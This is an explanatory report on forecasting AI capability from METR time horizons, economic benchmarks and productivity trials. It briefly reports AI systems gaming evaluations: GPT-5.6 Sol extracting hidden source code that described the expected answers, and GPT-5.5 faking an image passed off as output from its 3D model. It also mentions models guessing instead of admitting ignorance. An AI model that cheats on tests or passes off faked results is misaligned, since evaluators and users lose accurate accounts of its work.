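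Suppose an agent succeeds in 77% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 23% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. The log-odds of success are then about +1.2 and −1.2. Eight hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, and $\beta$ is 0.6. The log-odds reach zero after two doublings, so the 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below two hours, at about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

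A model may complete some tasks at its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore have raised its success rate only to about two thirds. If every attempt had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts at a task would almost certainly have produced at least one success.

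In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein explained why METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Models could answer science questions that very few people can answer, but they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein hoped that time would capture something closer to the number of steps a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, yet people who know how to solve one may do it just as quickly. Rein replied that METR wanted to leave expertise out. Leaving it out seems right for a question about the economy, because models' main weakness has been keeping a long project on course, not book knowledge.

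### The trend

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of 228 tasks, with more long ones, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by 6.9 in a year, compared with 3.3 at the slower rate.

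| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These estimates come from slightly different versions of the method, but the growth is far too large for that to explain it.

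A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take people. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

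Some of the growth after GPT-4 therefore came easily. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, and their finding doesn't make the latest gains look smaller, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the range where growth was easy. The best horizon grew about sixteenfold in the fourteen months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, doubling every three and a half months.

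### Where the tasks ran out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," Understanding AI reported.

Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the suite can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval for an early version's horizon as 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If those five tasks alone determined the horizon, with one attempt at each and the slope from the example above, succeeding at three instead of two would make the horizon about 2.5 times as long. The shorter tasks make the real estimate more stable, but they can't make up for the lack of long ones. METR now warns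 that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, which made the model's horizon hard to measure. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR endorsed none of the three figures, but judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

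*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than those used before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The trend has therefore continued past the old ceiling. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasting, now have the least certain lengths.

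### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast on January 14, 2026 that is a useful test of whether the trend can predict anything. She expected the longest 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance each of being below about 15 hours or above about 40. Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours. At the pace since 2019, the longest horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra forecast slightly more in case progress had sped up.

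Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. This was half of Cotra's median forecast, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would meet it. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents had written web browsers and compilers from detailed specifications. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

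So far, METR's 131-day doubling time looks better than either guess. Extending it from Opus 4.5 gives 41 hours, about a working week, at the end of 2026. This is good evidence that the trend can predict software ability about a year ahead, but it is only one year, and METR changed the tasks partway through. Cotra's first forecast also relied on METR's data, and was too low mainly because she gave more weight to the pace since 2019 than to the pace since 2023. Nobody could have been sure in January which would continue.

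### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

At 131 days each, they would take about 15 months. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview, a model would reach a month-long horizon in about July 2027. Kwa and colleagues had expected this between late 2028 and early 2031 when they extended the slower trend in 2025. The date depends on the starting point and the doubling time:

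| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview) | 131 days | 3.4 | 15 |
| 8.5 hours (bottom of its interval) | 131 days | 4.3 | 18 |
| 55 hours (top of its interval) | 131 days | 1.6 | 7 |
| 16 hours | 212 days | 3.4 | 24 |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra, roughly) | 3.6 months | 2.1 | 7 |

Even the slowest of these paths reaches a month-long horizon in spring 2028, two years after Mythos Preview. Uncertainty about the starting point matters little, because when the horizon doubles every few months, a lower start delays that date only briefly.

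All of these dates assume that growth continues at a steady rate and that month-long tasks are just longer versions of day-long ones. Cotra doubts the second assumption. Splitting the repair of a small bug among several people doesn't help, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long software project is often a collection of smaller jobs that a team can do in parallel. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a larger project while others carried out the parts, and the measured horizon might then rise sharply. Cotra thinks this will work for many software projects but not all, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

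A month-long horizon would still not mean that AI could do a month of any job. METR gives three reasons. The human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire or contractor than to those of an employee who already knows the project. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. Its tasks, like most benchmark tasks, are also much tidier than paid work.

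Most jobs also contain few month-long tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of a bookkeeper's month similarly consists of short, separate tasks. A horizon of a few hours might be long enough for nearly all of them. But an agent would still lack knowledge of the particular workplace, such as which client always pays late, and a longer horizon on software tasks would not necessarily provide it.

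### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin says he thinks METR's measurements are too flawed to support any of these conclusions. He mainly criticizes the estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR's original estimates used about three successful attempts per task, by people it had found mostly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, and gave a bonus for speed only to the fastest person on each task.

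The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with the work. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with a five-hour horizon might therefore be doing work that takes a knowledgeable employee an hour or less.

This is a serious objection to reading horizons as the working time of an experienced employee, but it affects the trend less. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The forecast date for a true month-long horizon would be 2.3 doublings, or ten months, later. An 18-fold error would delay it by only a year and a half.

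Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows. If GPT-4's four minutes is right but Mythos Preview's 16 hours should be four hours, the average doubling time between the two models would rise from 4.7 months to 6.3. Growth would be substantially slower, but still exponential and slightly faster than the pace METR reported in 2025.

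As Witkin points out, METR's published intervals also treat the human times as exact. In late November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including failed human attempts, which METR had ignored, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, so that flaw had made AI look less capable. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which might change the doubling time.

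Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR took from its main source. Eleven of these contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public without their solutions. *How to game the METR plot* adds that developers deliberately train models on the kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that METR uses. Memorised answers would make the horizons misleading even for software. Training on similar tasks improves a model's programming, so it would not make the horizons misleading for software, but it makes the trend a poor guide to work that developers have not trained for. Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain progress this large, because models now prove theorems whose proofs nobody had published.

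Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had examined this by scoring tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16, with points for features such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. No model tested at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

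Kwa and colleagues emphasise instead that models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the rest. Success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves. This is a good reply for moderately messy work. But no task scored above 8 for messiness, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so their data can't show whether models are improving as quickly at work of that kind.

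METR's Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, also responded to misreadings of the measure in a January 2026 post, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. In its answers to common questions, METR concedes much of what Witkin says about context and tidy tasks. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a flawed measure can still show a trend. ErnestScribbler's results and the continued growth on new tasks suggest that it can, at least for software.

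### Reliability and judgment

An agent with a 50% success rate can still be useful if someone can check its work quickly, as with code that comes with good tests. Many critics object that an employee who failed half the time would soon be fired, and firms do need much higher reliability where checking is slow or a mistake is expensive. On a curve with the slope in the earlier example, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of five minutes.

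METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects them to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two had almost identical doubling times in 2025. If METR is right, requiring higher reliability would delay the forecast milestones but not prevent them. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach one working month ten months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon would take nearly three years longer than the 50% horizon. The 99% figure is much less certain because it depends on the short-task end of METR's success curve, which METR has hardly tested.

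Data from real work suggest a longer delay. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, those internal figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

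If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, the difference METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times could account for a factor of 5 to 18 of this gap. Naam also had to estimate the METR horizons from scores on Epoch's index, which adds error. At the recent pace, a constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of just under two years.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This claim is more damaging, because if the gap keeps growing, the trend on tidy tasks will be a poor guide to when models will be able to do real work. But four months at one company is too short a record to show that the gap is growing, and staff may have given the better models messier tasks.

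METR's November tests also included a few tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have made some progress. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgment, so nobody can yet extrapolate a trend to predict when models will have it.

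## Uneven abilities and performance on paid work

Models are worse at judgment and some other tasks than their record in software would suggest. They outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that look no harder, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. This matters for economic forecasts because most jobs include both kinds of task, and employers need all of them done.

### The consultants' experiment of 2023

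The term comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran at the Boston Consulting Group within a year of ChatGPT's release. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026).

On an assignment to invent a product and plan its launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster, and received ratings about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier assessment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

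A brand-strategy case had the opposite result. Consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with subtle hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the lesson. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the hints in the interviews, and many consultants adopted its wrong conclusion. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

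These results are dated because GPT-4 was far weaker than current models. The researchers also chose the brand case because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. But it showed that experienced professionals couldn't tell where the tool would fail, even on work much like their own, and that a brief lesson didn't help them.

### Why abilities are uneven

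Much of the unevenness probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, as METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests. Benchmarks have a similar bias. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, although the related occupations account for only 3.5% of American jobs.

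Models also lack knowledge of particular workplaces, and employers often keep it from them to protect customers' privacy.

Models also learn little from one job to the next. A model's parameters don't change when it finishes a task, so it may repeat a mistake unless a developer retrains it or it can read a note about what went wrong. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills that people acquire through practice.

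AI lags at physical work for different reasons. The internet contains an enormous amount of text but few records of how it feels to tighten a bolt, and a million practice attempts cost more with a robot than with a program running code.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An uneven tool would be much easier to use if it declined to answer questions it would get wrong. Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis's October results, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

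Scoring rules can encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing is always worthwhile. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains from guessing only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and more than 75% sure when the penalty is three points. Large differences between models released in the same season suggest that developers have considerable control over this weakness.

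### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, on nine existing benchmarks, most of them outside METR's own software tasks. It found that time horizons differed widely between benchmarks, but their growth rates differed less.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
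|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving a Tesla | METR used a different method | about 20 months |

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was a little under two years behind programming. At the rate self-driving has improved, the same gain would take more than nine years.

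AI systems were strikingly weak at using computers, which people find easy. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* describes OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

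Models have since become better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and checking that a website works among the model's abilities. This fits METR's finding that computer use was improving about as fast as programming, but from a much lower starting point.

But METR's comparison doesn't cover most of the economy. None of the nine benchmarks tests much of the work of managers or nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster and more uniform than it is. For many of the benchmarks, METR had only an overall score, so it had to assume how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

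### When people judge the whole piece of work

Even within programming, models do worse when a person judges the whole result. In August 2025 METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the automatic tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and found that all of them needed more work before the projects could use them.

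All four successful attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to write the code. The agent's work was therefore useful, but its 38% success rate did not account for the fixes still needed.

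METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), examined SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 code changes by five models without knowing whether a model or a person had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were.

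METR adjusted the approval rates because reviewers don't always agree. The same maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passed the tests on 60% of problems but maintainers approved its solutions on only 24%, its adjusted rate would be 35%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

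Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the fault. METR does not conclude that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after getting comments, and METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

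METR also found that approval rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed attempts at 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one problem. On SWE-bench, at least, automatic tests mostly make models look better than they are.

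### Tests built from paid work

Three newer tests try to get closer to what employers and clients pay for.

OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals wrote the tasks, each of which requires a finished product, such as a legal brief. Experts then compare the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December, and in OpenAI's later results the best model scored roughly 74%.

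OpenAI treats a 50% "win or tie" rate as parity with experts, which is slightly generous because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and so "win or tie" 55%.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* separately ranks more recent models on GDPval's tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so they compare models with each other and not with people. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three models are nearly tied.

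The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

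Some of that rise may come from better test conditions. For the July results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it passed or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 a project, close to the $200 price of the median project. At that cost, an AI that succeeds on one project in six is not yet good value.

Wan and colleagues released EconEvals in July 2026 to test models on a broad range of work, based on the US Department of Labor's list of 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. Questions for 6.9% of the list's work activities come from a set of 4.5 million real chatbot conversations. The conversations had too little material on the other activities, so a language model wrote those questions. Another language model grades each answer by comparing it with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The questions cost under $1,000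 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

Wan and colleagues tested only ten older models on EconEvals, so it has no scores for the latest ones. Its estimates of how much time chatbots could save are more informative. A language model plays the part of a worker, breaks a task into steps and estimates how long each would take with and without a chatbot. An earlier method estimated that a chatbot would save a restaurant host 80 to 100% of the time spent taking reservations. The step-by-step method estimated less than 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system can do little more than draft messages.

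By this estimate, workers in 46.6% of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks. The earlier method gave 68.7%. Yet Anthropic's data show little or no use of Claude for 79.4% of the tasks with savings of that size. This lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind ability, but nobody timed real workers, and people may use other chatbots for those tasks.

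| Test | Who judges | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, against a professional's work | 47.6% as good or better (September 2025) | roughly 74% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | People, against a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| EconEvals | A language model, against o3-mini's answers | Time savings on half of tasks in 46.6% of occupations (July 2026) | the same |

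### Why the scores differ so much

AI appears to outperform most experts on GDPval but to do poorly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work being tested. GDPval's tasks are mostly office work, which suits a language model. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate design or video software and notice visual mistakes, and the Center for AI Safety considers computer use one of agents' weakest skills.

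A project can also fail because of one bad part. If a project has $n$ parts and each is acceptable with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole project is acceptable with probability $q^n$. If $q$ is 95%, a project with 6 parts succeeds about 74% of the time and one with 36 parts about 16% of the time. The same model could therefore get both headline scores without being any worse at the individual parts.

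This can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that agents should do worse on projects that take people longer, and the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. The type of skill seems to matter more than the length of the project, so a longer time horizon in software is a poor guide to when agents will be able to do this work.

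Scores also depend heavily on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier models, but it scored newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the picture was fake, but an AI judge that struggles with design software may never open it.

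None of these tests covers a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could replace the people who do such work.

### Whether the weak spots will close

People draw two conclusions from models' uneven abilities. Some expect each new generation to fix the last one's weaknesses, so employers need only wait. Others expect models to stay weak at tasks whose results are hard to check, because developers can't train models for skills they can't measure.

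Both views predict rapid progress in mathematics and computer use, where a program can check whether a proof is valid or a form is complete, so progress there can't show which view is right. Work that only people can judge is a better test, and models have improved at that too. Human judges score both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In METR's review of code changes, the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which automatic tests mostly don't measure.

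The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks. Mertens and colleagues found continuous improvement across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow kinds of task while others barely moved. However, they included only tasks that a language model could plausibly do with text, which leaves out physical work and much of the work that depends on knowing a workplace.

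Models do improve at work that no program can grade, so the strong version of the pessimistic view is wrong. A weaker version fits the evidence well: models improve at such work later and less reliably. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on five out of six freelance projects, in the same year that models began to prove famous theorems.

How quickly this changes may depend on whether language models can learn to judge such work themselves. METR suggests that if they can, developers could use their judgments as a reward in training. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to expect that they can, since the automated judge ranked the models almost correctly and the critic agent helped workers improve their projects. But if the judge overlooks flaws, a model trained on its judgments may only learn to make bad work look better.

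The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose about sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026. Another rise of that size would bring the score to about 58% in spring 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the agents' tools and budgets changed between them, but the low score in 2026 does not guarantee that the score will still be low a year later.

### A job with ten tasks

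Suppose an employee does ten tasks a week, each taking four hours, and AI can do eight of them well. The job would still take more than the eight hours needed for the other two tasks, because someone has to check the AI's work. If the employee doesn't know in advance which two tasks the AI will get wrong, they have to check all ten results and then redo two, instead of checking eight and doing the other two alone from the start.

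| Time to check one task | Hours a week if the employee knows which two AI gets wrong | Hours a week if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 18 |
| 2 hours | 24 | 28 |
| 3 hours | 32 | 38 |

AI frees more than half of a forty-hour week when checking is quick, as with code that has good tests, but between two and eight hours when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If the model flagged the tasks it couldn't do, the employee would move from the last column to the middle one. An employee who skipped the checks would save the most time but deliver two bad results a week, much as many of the consultants did in 2023.

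Suppose a firm has ten such employees and each can do the job in 16 hours. Four people could produce what ten did before. The firm could cut six jobs if customers want no more than they already buy, but it would need all ten employees if lower prices bring in two and a half times as much business. In either case it would still need some employees, because the two remaining tasks need a person. If those tasks require rare skills, the employees who stay may be able to ask for higher pay, but if almost anyone can do them, the firm can hire cheaper staff.

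Firms can also rearrange tasks into different jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings are good for freelancers who win such projects, but they don't show what happened to freelancers whose old projects disappeared.

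Further progress would change the job gradually. If each check took an hour and the employee knew what the AI could do, the work week would fall from 16 hours to 13 once the AI mastered a ninth task, and to 10 once it mastered the tenth. The remaining hours would all be checks, and would disappear only when the firm trusted the AI enough to stop checking its work.

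## What productivity and employment data show

In the ten-task example, AI saved an employee between 2 and 24 hours a week, depending mostly on how long the checks took. Researchers have tried to measure the actual saving by timing people at work, and economists have looked for effects in company revenue, national output and payrolls. The effects get smaller from individual workers to firms to the national economy. Several large trials find gains of roughly 15 to 25%, most executives report no change at their firms, and economists disagree about whether AI has raised national productivity.

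### Timing programmers

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of studies up to March 2026, reports that the programmers had expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

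METR's sample of sixteen people was small, and AI may have helped them less because they already knew their projects well. The gap between how much time they believed AI saved them and what METR measured matters more, because many estimates of AI's economic effect rely on people's own reports of time saved.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in completion time, so a negative number means programmers were faster with AI.

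| Programmers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means doing about 22% more work per hour. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

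This could greatly distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not affect the other six. The true time saving is 20%. If the programmer holds back three of those four from the study, METR sees only seven tasks and measures a saving of 7%.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. However, people can be attached to a tool that doesn't save them time, as the first experiment suggests. Some participants also worked on something else while their agents ran, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken.

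Larger trials have mostly found gains. Imas describes three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, with nearly 5,000 programmers in total. The programmers completed 26% more code changes with AI, although a smaller share of their builds succeeded. At a software firm with 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 to 15%. Less experienced agents improved by 30 to 35%, while the most skilled barely improved.

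Doing more tasks doesn't always earn a business more money. In a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, access to a GPT-4 adviser had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse.

### Better models and the people who use them

These trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Knowing whether people become more productive as models improve would help predict how the next generation of models will affect the economy. Merali (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* by giving over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI.

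Each additional year of model progress cut the time people took per task by about 8%, equivalent to nearly 9% more work per hour, but didn't improve the quality of their work. On analytical tasks, which experts graded out of 7, people working without AI averaged 3.5 and people with AI averaged about 4.35, regardless of how good their model was. The experts also graded answers that the models produced alone. These scored about 3.5 for the weaker models and over 6 for the best, so people improved the weaker models' work but made the best models' work worse.

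They lost money by doing so. Merali paid $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, which the best models would usually have earned without help. Merali suggests that people aim for a standard they consider good enough. They may also struggle to recognise an answer much better than one they could write. In either case, firms would get the full benefit of a better model only if they trusted it to work with less human editing.

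The experiment tested a way of using AI that is already becoming dated. Participants typed questions into a chatbot with little access to tools, and their tasks took about 26 minutes on average. On tasks that required other software, newer models brought no statistically clear gain in speed. The quality result may not hold for agents, because an agent that delivers a finished file gives people fewer chances to make the work worse.

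METR's time horizons have recently grown nearly sevenfold a year, while the time Merali's participants needed for their tasks fell by 8% for each year of model progress. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a tenfold longer time horizon will make workers even twice as productive. But the two measures use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't mean that most of the progress is wasted.

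### What executives report

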